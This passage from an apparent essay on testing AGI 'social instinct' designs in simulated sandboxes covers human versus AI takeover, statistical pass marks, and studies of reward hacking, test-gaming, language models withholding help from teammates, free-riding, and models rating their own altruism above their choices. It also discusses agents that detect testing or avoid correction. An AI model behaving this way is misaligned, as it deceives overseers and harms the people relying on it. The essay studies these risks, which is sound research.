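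A faithful copy of the parental drive would include such conditions. An AGI might have enough resources never to face the worst choices mothers face, but parents also do far more for their own children than for other people's, and an AGI might treat its copies or successors as its children. If it saw people as its children, it might overrule them for their own good, as parents overrule toddlers. Parents also answer to relatives, neighbours and courts, so we don't know how well children would fare if nobody could intervene.

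### Rulers with little restraint

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's pessimist quotes Lord Acton's line that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The optimist answers with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, who had a great deal of power and, in the optimist's view, "stayed pretty sane and humble".

Lee is a weak counterexample. The optimist admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute. Lee had to win elections, and his small country depended on foreign trade. His record is also mixed, since his government held political opponents without trial. Finally, the optimist found this example by looking for a ruler who had turned out well.

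One ruler, even picked at random, would be very weak evidence about rulers in general. If 30 randomly chosen rulers had all behaved decently, a standard 95% confidence calculation would still allow for nearly 10% of rulers to be bad. With one decent ruler, it would allow for 95%. One good ruler with absolute power would refute Acton's maxim, read literally, but the Robustness standard requires that power corrupt nobody, which one bad ruler is enough to disprove.

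Rulers with few restraints seem to vary a lot in their effects. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared countries' economic growth before and after leaders died in office, and reported in 2005 that individual leaders mattered most in autocracies. Growth is a poor measure of kindness, but the result suggests that a ruler's character and judgment matter more when restraints are weak.

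Byrnes's optimist also argues, without relying on Lee, that even if people need an occasional risk of being caught to stay decent, researchers could look for the mechanism behind that need and adjust it in an AGI. The pessimist thinks the need is too fundamental to adjust.

### Takeover by a person or by an AI

If people handle power this badly, keeping AI under human control may be less reassuring than it sounds. Tom Davidson argues this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, January 2025). He compares an AI taking over the world with a person or small group using AI to take it over, and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

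Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and that everyday life still does. AI developers, by contrast, try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor an AI much more closely than society can monitor a person. He therefore expects future AIs, on average, to meet human moral standards better than a random person would.

But someone who takes over the world is likely to be more narcissistic, manipulative or callous than a random person, and might also be sadistic or vengeful. An AI that seizes power is also worse than the average AI, because its training must have failed somehow. Davidson thinks this failure could be limited, however, since training might have given the AI good goals without making it willing to accept human control. He also expects an AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although the human could follow an AI's advice.

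Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about several of these steps. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the argument works if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. He thought the difficulty affects both how likely an AI takeover is and how bad the AI's values would be after one. He expected alignment to get harder as developers rewarded models more for results. Davidson had raised a similar concern that training on automated tasks might teach an AI to care about things like making good use of resources, which could lead to a future with almost no value for people.

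Another commenter argued that an AI is much more likely than a human to cause extinction, because its goals could be almost anything, whereas hardly any competent person wants humanity dead. Someone else answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator who could replace everyone with more agreeable AIs might not bother to keep people alive. The first commenter thought that most human desires are about other people, and that AI substitutes wouldn't satisfy them. A badly ruled population might also recover, unlike an extinct one.

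Davidson was writing about AIs trained much like today's language models, and a brain-like AGI with human social drives would fall somewhere between his two cases. If its designers required it to match people, they would reproduce the spite and sadism that make human takeover frightening. Leaving out the hostile drives should reduce that danger. But if designers leave out too much, or copy the friendly drives badly, they may create the other problem, an agent whose goals no human would share.

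### Beyond any human's power

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but an AGI might eventually need nobody. This could make it treat people better or worse. Davidson suggests that bad people often mistreat others to get something, so a dictator who already had everything might behave better. The letter experiment fits this, since people without money worries returned more letters. But people are also kind to those they need, and a ruler who needed no one would lose that reason for kindness. Historical evidence can't settle the question because no ruler has been in that position.

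The laboratory evidence doesn't cover power on that scale either. Bendahan and colleagues varied the number of followers from one to three and the possible gain from 50 points to 150. Behaviour got worse over that range, but nobody can confidently extend the trend to billions of people.

Testers could repeat these experiments in a simbox and then go beyond the human range. They could raise the gain while keeping each victim's loss the same, add victims, or remove the agent's need for others. Within the human range, agents should behave roughly like the Swiss students if the theory behind the specification is right. Beyond it there are no human scores, so H(*c*) doesn't exist and testers can't apply the Matching standard or the Improvement standard, but they can still apply a fixed floor.

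## Whether care survives growth in ability

The Swiss students became more selfish when they gained followers, but no cleverer. An AGI might instead become far more able without gaining power over anyone. If programmers kept it on an isolated computer, where it could read every book ever written and talk to people but do nothing else, it might still understand the world better than its programmers within weeks. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that armchair philosophy could be enough to severely change an agent's basic concepts. The AGI's motives might therefore change before it left the computer.

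Gains in ability and power will often come together, because ability helps an agent get power. Testers can still separate them in a simulation. To test power alone, they can give an ordinary agent a weapon the others cannot resist. To test ability alone, they can let every agent grow at the same rate, which keeps the balance of power roughly equal. An agent that becomes callous in the second test has done so without gaining much power over the others.

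Human examples offer little guidance on whether care survives growth in ability. Byrnes sees no obvious correlation between intelligence and prosocial goals. He cites two brilliant people, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was a good person as far as he can tell, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he plainly despises. Shockley shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted racist theories of intelligence. Two examples can't establish much, and clever people differ from others in many ways besides intelligence. Even if researchers found solid evidence for or against a correlation, Byrnes would be reluctant to extend the finding far beyond the human range. The cleverest people still have human-sized brains and human lifespans, and an AGI might have neither limit.

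### Who counts as someone

Sympathy Reward can only make an agent care about things it believes have feelings. Byrnes worries about mistakes in both directions. A false negative could leave the agent as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. A false positive could make it care about teddy bears and spend resources on them that could have helped people.

In Byrnes's account, people have innate detectors for faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. These reliably lead them to care about family members and not about bacteria, but people vary a lot in how they respond to cases in between. Some care about the feelings of flies. Others think of bees as little machines until they read a blog post or their friends start caring about bees. Byrnes speculates that realistic statues generally seemed alive to adults in the Near East until a gradual cultural change around 1300–800 BC,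 which might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, similar innate drives produced quite different moral circles in different centuries.

Motivation also affects who gets sympathy. Byrnes thinks people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, partly based on which feels better. Sharing someone's pain is unpleasant, so an agent has an incentive to see the sufferer as something that doesn't count. A more able agent might be better at finding ways to do this. For example, it could learn to think of people purely as chemical processes, which have never triggered its sympathy.

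False positives can also become more serious as ability grows. Suppose an agent gives a teddy bear a thousandth of the weight it gives a person. With one bear in the room, nobody would notice the error. But if the agent learned to manufacture 80 trillion bears, they would outweigh the world's 8 billion people by ten to one.

Programmers could build good detectors for human faces and voices with existing technology. Byrnes would tune them to people rather than animals, and rely on people's concern for animals to protect animals. He adds that most people want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice from them, which is a weak form of protection.

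The detectors determine only what an agent cares about at first. Testers could show agents of increasing ability the same borderline cases, such as a foreigner, a person who communicates only in writing, a doll and a recorded voice. If agents stop caring about people or start caring about dolls as ability grows, the specification has a problem that a test at one level of ability would miss.

### Outcomes against conduct

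A more able agent can find more ways to get what it wants. AI safety researchers describe a "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which designers forbid a harmful plan and the agent chooses the most similar plan they didn't forbid. Byrnes worries that something similar could happen inside an agent that has desires about both conduct and outcomes. Its desires about conduct would block the direct route to an outcome, and its desires about outcomes would lead it to a slower one.

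His example is the norm-following AGI that slowly steers society towards bliss. To illustrate how it could succeed with invented numbers, suppose public acceptance of compulsory pleasure machines starts at 0 on a 100-point scale, and the AGI thinks it wrong to shift opinion by more than 1 point at a time. By shifting opinion 1 point a month, it would bring acceptance to 100 in a little over eight years without breaking its rule. If it instead thought it wrong to shift opinion by more than 10 points in total, it would stop after ten months.

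Byrnes's optimist, who trusts the agent's foresight, expects the second kind of agent. The pessimist replies that the drift needn't be conscious, since human culture has changed enormously with barely any forethought. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AGI could plan ahead.

The pessimist accuses the optimist of inconsistency, since desires about conduct were supposed to be safe because they don't aim at future outcomes, but now they have to be farsighted enough to protect the future. The optimist replies that Approval Reward always produces a mixture of desires about conduct and desires about future outcomes, and that an agent could think of its life as a story in which it treats people well today and also helps bring about a good future. The pessimist points out that these aims will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the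 future part of the story will affect what the agent does now. The optimist admits this but still prefers a plan that might work to having no plan.

The optimist points out that ordinary people don't force pleasure machines on each other. The pessimist agrees that they don't in the short term, but suspects that humanity is heading that way in the long term.

Greater ability gives an agent more foresight, which supports the view that its care will survive, but also more indirect ways to act, which supports the opposite view. Care will survive only if the agent uses its foresight to check the total effect of its actions. Testers could find out whether it does by running a simulated society for several generations and comparing its norms at the start and end. They could also copy some of the original inhabitants and ask the copies whether they would have agreed to the change.

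### If feelings keep updating, and if they stop

Even an agent with the right moral circle and plenty of foresight has to keep learning. Byrnes separates learning facts from learning what to want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief, and someone who enjoys a new hobby gains a desire. An AGI must keep learning facts to be useful, but programmers could limit or stop changes in its desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes explains why neither allowing these changes nor restricting them is safe.

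Suppose an AGI works in a care home. A system labels each of the AGI's actions as comforting or not by reading people's faces and voices, and the AGI comes to feel good about comforting people. In its first year, it comforts a grieving widow by sitting with her, listening to her and answering her honestly. Then it learns enough about nerves to build a device that relaxes her face and steadies her voice but does nothing for her grief.

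If the AGI's feelings keep updating, it will come to feel as good about using the device as it did about listening, because the labelling system detects a calm face and labels the action as comforting. The device is also quicker, so the AGI uses it instead, and the home is soon full of people who look calm but are miserable. The learning process has worked correctly, but it has fitted the AGI's desires to the labels instead of to what the programmers meant by them. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

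Suppose the programmers stop the updates after the first year. The AGI never comes to associate the device with good feelings, and it goes on listening. But it also keeps learning facts, and by the fifth year it understands grief as a process in memory that it can edit. Would erasing the widow's memories of her husband comfort her? Comforting her used to mean easing her distress, being honest, keeping her company and letting her remain herself, all at once. Now these goals conflict, and the AGI's old feeling about comfort doesn't determine which matters most.

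Byrnes suggests that an agent in such a situation might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old idea of comfort with new concepts that have no feelings attached. It could then edit the widow's memories with complete indifference.

The last possibility resembles an older problem, which de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world and the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer be well defined. The agent then can't plan until it has resolved this. People seldom face a severe version of the problem. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2012 that even losing faith in God leaves most of a person's picture of the world intact, including other people.

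A person deciding about the widow's memories would consider the case from several angles and notice how each one felt. Byrnes says this gives people too much confidence in words like "flourishing". When they ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own social instincts. An AGI with only a fixed feeling about the word can't do that, but one with human-like social instincts could, which is a good argument for Byrnes's approach. However, its instincts would then have to keep shaping its feelings, which brings back the risk from the first branch.

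### Selective updates

Human compassion seems to avoid part of the dilemma by updating only some of the time. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of secret deals. On the first day, he can prevent 100,000 HIV infections by putting a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, he can get a small bubble tea for his spouse by destroying a planet of happy aliens, and he refuses. An agent rewarded only for visible results might have learned from the early deals that causing hidden harm leads to reward.

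Byrnes explains the difference with a learned detector for other people. The detector learns only when the senses pick up an actual person, but it keeps working when nobody is there. People can therefore feel sympathy for an absent friend without gradually learning that the friend's absence makes betrayal painless.

This mechanism wouldn't help in the care home example, because the widow is present and looks calm, and the AGI would keep learning from her. An AGI that met people only through text might have the opposite problem, since its detector would hardly ever update.

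One reader of the post doubted that innate instincts account for so much of morality. The reader argued that much of it comes from culture and reasoning, and that people then come to feel it. For most of history, the reader noted, people lived beside slaves without objecting, so seeing others suffer was clearly not enough to produce compassion. The reader also thought that an AGI might reconsider hard cases much as people do. If the reader is right, a specification might extend to new situations better than Byrnes fears, but the AGI's culture would matter more than he expects.

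Byrnes describes a related "value drift dilemma". If designers lock in a value such as the wrongness of torture, they prevent moral growth and make the AGI brittle, but if they don't, they can't predict what it will eventually want. He admits to going round in circles, rejecting one approach because it locks values in and the next because it doesn't. He now accepts both dilemmas as facts of life, since human societies face them too. He leans towards not locking values in, just as he would let feelings keep updating.

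Byrnes hopes that the AGI will use foresight to protect what it cares about. He avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them, and an AGI could likewise avoid experiences that would make it callous. In that case, greater ability would help care survive. But an AGI that was already callous could use the same foresight to avoid correction.

### Larger networks in two games

These arguments concern agents that don't exist yet. Experiments so far have used much simpler agents, mostly without social drives, but they show that greater ability can change behaviour in either direction.

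*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of selfish agents on two games. In Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

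The researchers compared two sizes of neural network. The larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, because they were better at learning the more difficult behaviour in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples in Gathering, and coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone in Wolfpack.

Other changes to the agents each had the same effect in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience cooperated more. So even in these tiny worlds, the effect of greater ability on cooperation depended on which ability grew.

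The result about patience doesn't hold everywhere. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which selfish learners learn to cooperate because they value the future over a short-term temptation. The findings are compatible because aggression is the patient strategy in Gathering, where firing the beam takes time now but brings more apples later.

A social-instinct specification would change what the agents find rewarding, which Leibo and colleagues didn't do. But skill would still matter, because working out what a stranger needs and deceiving the stranger convincingly are both hard, and a larger network might get better at both.

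### Sudden changes under flawed rewards

Any specification will probably contain mistakes, so it matters whether more able agents exploit them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulations: traffic control, a pandemic, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, with network sizes that varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored them on the true goal.

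In five of the nine cases, the true score fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. One case involved a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the flawed reward used high average speed instead. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road for good. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but average journey time also rose because the stopped car never arrived.

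A badly written Sympathy Reward could fail in much the same way. If it averaged the happiness of everyone the agent could see, a clever enough agent might raise the average by keeping unhappy people out of sight.

Greater ability did no such harm in the other four cases. In one version of the Atari game, the flawed reward favoured surviving without shooting, and agents with larger networks flew better and scored more true points. But the kind of ability mattered here too. When the team trained an Atari agent for longer on a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, its true score rose at first and then fell. Pan and colleagues conclude that watching trends won't catch every failure, because performance may drop suddenly with little warning.

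### Cheating by language models

More recent studies of reward hacking use language models, which are far more capable than Pan's agents, and several find that more capable models cheat less. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents could see some of the tests for their programs but not others. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

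In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with a fairly good reward and clean data, the rate of reward hacking fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 16.6% at 4 billion, 14.5% at 8 billion and 11.9% at 32 billion. With a cruder reward based only on outcomes, training pushed even the largest model in the wrong direction. Greater ability therefore reduced the damage from a flawed reward but did not eliminate it.

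A falling cheating rate can also be misleading. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less cheating among more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that the models had begun to cheat only on harder tasks. As their agents improve, testers of a social-instinct specification would need to use stronger temptations and less obvious opportunities to misbehave.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend in a coding environment, where cheating appeared only in models that were above a certain size and had developed a measurable ability to predict what the automatic grader would accept. That ability could serve as a warning sign. Forecasts may also help. *SimHack* (2026) used reference training runs to predict when cheating would begin in new runs, including runs with models of other sizes. Neither method has yet been shown to forecast a loss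 of sympathy.

### Clever models that don't help

Experiments on cooperation bear more directly on care than reward hacking does, and they show no simple link with ability. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave groups of ten identical agents tasks that required information held by other members, and instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Agents lost nothing by sharing. Across eight language models from 2025, the correlation between general capability and group performance was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

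The researchers then tried to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, software sent all the requests and the models only had to answer them. In another, software answered every request and the models only had to ask for information and submit their work. Scores are percentages of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

| Model | Ordinary play | Software asks, model answers | Model asks, software answers |
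|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work well when others' help was automatic, but it gave little help itself. Its written reasoning also showed it deciding to withhold information. The weaker o3-mini is harder to interpret because it answered about 95% of requests in ordinary play. It may have struggled to handle the many automatic requests rather than refused them. A small bonus for sharing improved the uncooperative models' performance, which fits the idea that they lacked motive rather than skill.

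Testers need to distinguish care from ability in simulated agents too. If larger agents help more, they may care more or just be better at helping. Testers could tell which by automating the difficult part of helping.

Averages can also hide a change for the worse. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each player gets 20 tokens a round and can put some into a common pool, which grows by 60% and is shared equally among its members. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns the most by keeping its tokens and still taking a share of the pool. OpenAI's o3-mini played the game at three levels of reasoning.

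| Reasoning | Average contribution | Gave 15 tokens or more | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |

More reasoning steadily raised the average contribution, but the highest setting also produced by far the most free riders, which the averages alone would not show. The four models without special reasoning training contributed more than o1-mini, a reasoning model. They averaged 13.7 to 18.7 tokens with no free riders, while o1-mini averaged 5.4. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which smaller models did worse because they used up shared resources despite good intentions.

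Some human patterns of behaviour may not appear in language models of any size. Human groups usually contribute more when members can punish each other, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain at any model scale tested. None of these results shows how an agent with Sympathy Reward would develop, because language models learn largely from human text. But they do show that kindness and human-like behaviour don't come automatically with ability.

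### A trend instead of one score

A success criterion for a social-instinct specification therefore has to cover several levels of ability. The earlier M(agent, condition) becomes M(agent, condition, ability), and testers look at how the lowest score changes as ability rises. The scores below are invented, and each is the lowest for any agent in any condition at that level of ability. The agents' ability doubles from each column to the next on some agreed measure, and the floor is again 40.

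| Specification | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 68 | 65 | 61 | 56 |
| E | 50 | 52 | 55 | 57 | 58 |
| F | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 20 |

A test at level 1 would rank D first and E last. Both stay above the floor at all five levels, but D's losses grow by a point with each doubling. If that continues, D will score 35 at level 8 and fail, while E shows no sign of decline. Testers should therefore require that the lowest score stays above the floor and doesn't fall as ability rises.

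Specification F shows why a good trend isn't enough. Testers who stopped at level 4 would have seen only steady improvement before care collapsed in the next, more able generation. Smaller steps between levels would help them find such a drop, but only if it occurs within the range they test.

Researchers also need to repeat the test for different kinds of ability, such as network size, knowledge, planning and length of experience, and they should let some agents become more capable after their motives have formed. Most of the scaling experiments above compare separate models or separately trained agents, but the dilemma about updating concerns one agent that changes over time. A specification might produce kind agents at every network size and still fail when one of them learns something that changes its idea of a person.

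Programmers could limit a real AGI to the highest level of ability they had tested. They could fix its network size and speed, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so its ability would still grow. They would have to keep testing it after they deployed it.

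## How high the pass mark should be and what evidence would meet it

No finite number of tests can prove that an agent will never fall below the floor. Testers therefore have to decide what chance of failure they will accept and how sure they want to be that the true chance is lower.

### Safer than a new person, or safe enough

Jacob Cannell's pass mark is relative. In the comments on *the shard theory alignment scheme*, a post on LessWrong, Cannell wrote that agents with good test results would be "safe relative to deploying new humans". He didn't spell out the argument, but it seems to go like this:

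1. Society accepts the risk that comes with each new person, although some people grow up to be cruel.
2. Tests can show that a new AGI is no more likely than a new person to turn out cruel.
3. A cruel AGI would do no more harm than a cruel person.
4. Therefore society should accept the risk that comes with a new AGI.

Critics who want an absolute limit argue from the harm that one agent could do:

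1. A very powerful agent that failed could do harm that nobody could stop or undo.
2. Good behaviour by other agents, before or afterwards, wouldn't make up for that harm.
3. Therefore the chance that any agent ever fails has to be below a fixed limit, whatever the figure for people is.

The disagreement is mostly about the third premise of the first argument. Suppose one new person in 100 is cruel and ruins ten lives, so the average new person ruins a tenth of a life. If a cruel AGI would ruin all 8 billion lives, its chance of being cruel could be at most 1 in 80 billion for its average harm to be as low. A relative threshold based on harm can therefore be stricter than any absolute limit testers could hope to check.

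Cannell could instead compare the AGI with a person who had the same power. An AGI with a 5% chance of becoming a tyrant would then pass if a person's chance was 20%. But a 5% risk is far too high unless somebody is going to hold that power anyway.

Cannell's simbox essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, suggests a third comparison, with the risk of waiting. It warns against letting "the perfect be the enemy of the good", because an AGI that seeks power for itself may arrive first. If waiting is dangerous enough, accepting a large risk can be safer. But a careless group can use the same argument by exaggerating how dangerous its rivals are.

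An absolute limit on risk has to cover all deployed agents together. If society accepts a 1% chance that any of 1,000 independently trained agents will fail, each agent's chance of failing can be at most about 1 in 100,000.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers train *n* agents from one specification, each in its own simulated childhood, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

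| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

At a thousand times human speed, which Byrnes thinks is possible, a simulated twenty-year childhood would take about a week, and 1,000 machines running one agent each could finish 30,000 childhoods in about seven months. Cannell thinks large speed-ups are less likely on graphics chips.

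*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to simbox tests. If the tests expose only half of the callous agents, the bound doubles, and 300 clean runs show only that fewer than 2% are callous. Tests that end after twenty simulated years can't expose an agent that turns callous in year fifty.

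One failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so testers who wanted a bound of 1% would need about 470 runs instead of 300. They might be tempted to keep testing until the results looked good, but the ordinary calculation isn't valid if the results determine when they stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that holds no matter when the developer stops.

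Their bound applies to kinds of failure that testing hasn't revealed yet, since developers can often fix the kinds they have seen. It builds on the 1953 Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs revealed four kinds of failure once each, that chance is about 0.4%. The basic guarantee requires each test situation to be drawn independently from the situations the system will meet in use, but nobody knows what situations an AGI will meet, and the AGI may itself change them.

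### Better temptations

Testers can also learn more from each run by calculating how far a clean result should shift the odds that a system is dangerous, as Kaur (2026) does in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a dangerous model does something harmful once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.77, so someone who thought danger 50% likely beforehand should still think it 43% likely.

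Suppose a tester can provoke harm from 90% of dangerous systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the tester provokes no harm, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, which lowers a 50% probability to 10%. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts, all without harm, to lower it as far.

One good temptation in a simbox may provide as much evidence as years of ordinary village life. Cannell's final choice between ruling and dying for others could be such a temptation, if callous agents nearly always chose to rule and caring ones seldom did. Nobody knows how often either kind would. Testers could estimate the rate for callous agents by training agents without Sympathy Reward and counting how many chose to rule. Making a temptation stronger doesn't always help, because if callous and caring agents give in equally often, the result provides no evidence about which kind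 an agent is.

### Three hundred runs that count as twenty

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each run is a fresh draw. Agents in a simbox share a design, a world and a set of judges, so whatever makes one of them behave well may make the others behave well too. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of agents in each world, and *r* is the correlation between the results of agents in the same world, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (identical results). The table applies the correction to 300 clean runs in ten worlds of 30 agents each.

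| Correlation within a world | Effective runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The correlation could be high, because Cannell's estimate of how many agents a cluster could run assumes they share most of their skills and memories. Testers would learn more from many small worlds than from a few crowded ones, although small worlds have less social life to test.

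*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero failure rates reported by AI companies. An OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at one task, and an Anthropic figure counted tasks that a model had tried up to 30 times each. Neither count can simply be used as the number of trials, *n*, in a calculation that requires independent trials. A reported rate of 0% may also hide some failures, because 4 in 1,000 rounds to 0%.

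Kaur describes a worse case, in which a system works out that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole test. A thousand clean trials then reveal little more than that single decision. Cannell hopes to avoid this by raising agents that have no concept of a computer or a simulation.

### Choosing among many candidates

Cannell expects to need several rounds of experiments to find the right "seed", meaning all of an AGI's code but none of what it has learned. He also imagines many teams competing on simbox tests. The more candidates there are, the more bad ones will pass by luck.

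A specification that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. Suppose 98 of 100 specifications are bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, while the other 2 are good and always pass. On average, 4.9 bad specifications pass along with the 2 good ones, so about 71% of those that pass are bad.

| Independent tests passed | Good specifications left | Bad specifications left, on average | Share that are bad |
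|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.9 | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.245 | 11% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.6% |

Running more tests will weed out bad specifications that passed by luck, but not those that passed because every test misses the same flaw.

Programmers who adjust a failed specification and test it again are also choosing among candidates, even if they think of every version as the same specification. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 will pass. According to a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, trial and error with the same tests creates selection pressure that undermines them. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret until the programmers have finished, and by reporting how many versions failed before one passed.

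### The same code in another world

All these calculations concern simulated agents. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes strongly supports simbox tests and wants people to start building the software for them now. But he regards the tests as "an extra layer of protection" on top of other reasons to expect safety, because the same training procedure might produce caring agents in a simbox and dangerous ones in reality.

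After a successful test, programmers could release an agent that grew up in the simbox, but it would have learned to care about the simbox's inhabitants, and it might not see people as the same sort of thing. Or they could run the same code again and let a new agent grow up in the real world. That agent would have different experiences, so it might learn to want different things. Either agent would keep learning after its release.

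The precautions that make a simbox secure also make it less realistic. Agents that have never heard of computers are unlikely to try to escape from one, but a real AGI will find out that it is software and that others can copy or edit it. Byrnes thinks this discovery could be dangerous, is hard to reason about in advance, and would be risky to test even in a simbox.

Cannell proposes testing agents in so many kinds of situation that the real world falls within the range. He thinks this may be easier than simulating nuclear weapons, because altruism doesn't depend on getting the physics exactly right. Byrnes asked whether the simbox would contain actual humans, since leaving them out would make it very different from reality. Cannell replied that humans might take part early on but wouldn't be necessary later, and pointed to his plan to train agents to care about many kinds of being.

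He also pointed out that people born in AD 2000 grew up in a very different world from people born in AD 0, apparently without much effect on how well their values fit with other people's. He argued that any useful method for AGI should be at least as robust. This comparison is somewhat too reassuring, because attitudes to slavery changed enormously between those dates, and nobody in either period could copy themselves, as an AGI might.

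Broad coverage helps, but only if the tests vary the conditions that turn out to matter. Testing an agent in a thousand simulated climates would not show how it treats people who think a thousand times more slowly than it does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about current AI evaluations, which rely on the assumption that test tasks are a good proxy for real ones.

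More runs can't make up for a condition missing from the simbox. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simbox lacks something that would make the agents callous in reality. The total risk could then be about 11% after 300 clean runs, and still just over 10% after 30,000.

### Score what agents do

Asking agents about their motives would take much less work than simulating their lives, but *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found a gap between what language models claimed and what they chose. The study gave 24 models a questionnaire about their own altruism and 17 either/or choices, such as whether to keep $100 or donate it all. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

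Eighteen of the 24 models had self-ratings more than five percentage points above their scores. Grok-4-fast's self-rating was 89% and its score was 56%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's self-rating was 81% and its score was 85%. Models with higher self-ratings tended to make somewhat more altruistic choices, but the correlation was only 0.36 and could be due to chance. With so few models, Andric couldn't rule out a moderately strong relationship.

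The size of the average gap means little, because questionnaire scores and shares of choices are measured in different units. Harder choices would have widened the gap without changing the models. Comparing individual models is more useful, since a tester who relied on self-description would have ranked Grok-4-fast above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Even the choices were a weak test of conduct. The models answered with a single letter, gave up nothing and were supposed to be advising a friend. In a pilot study that also offered a balanced option, every model chose that option every time, so the results didn't distinguish between the models.

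Language models are not brain-like agents, and they learned to describe themselves partly from human text. A brain-like AGI might have a different reason to flatter itself, because Approval Reward would make it want others to think well of it. Testers should therefore score what it gives up for others, especially when it thinks nobody will find out.

### Reasons to expect good conduct

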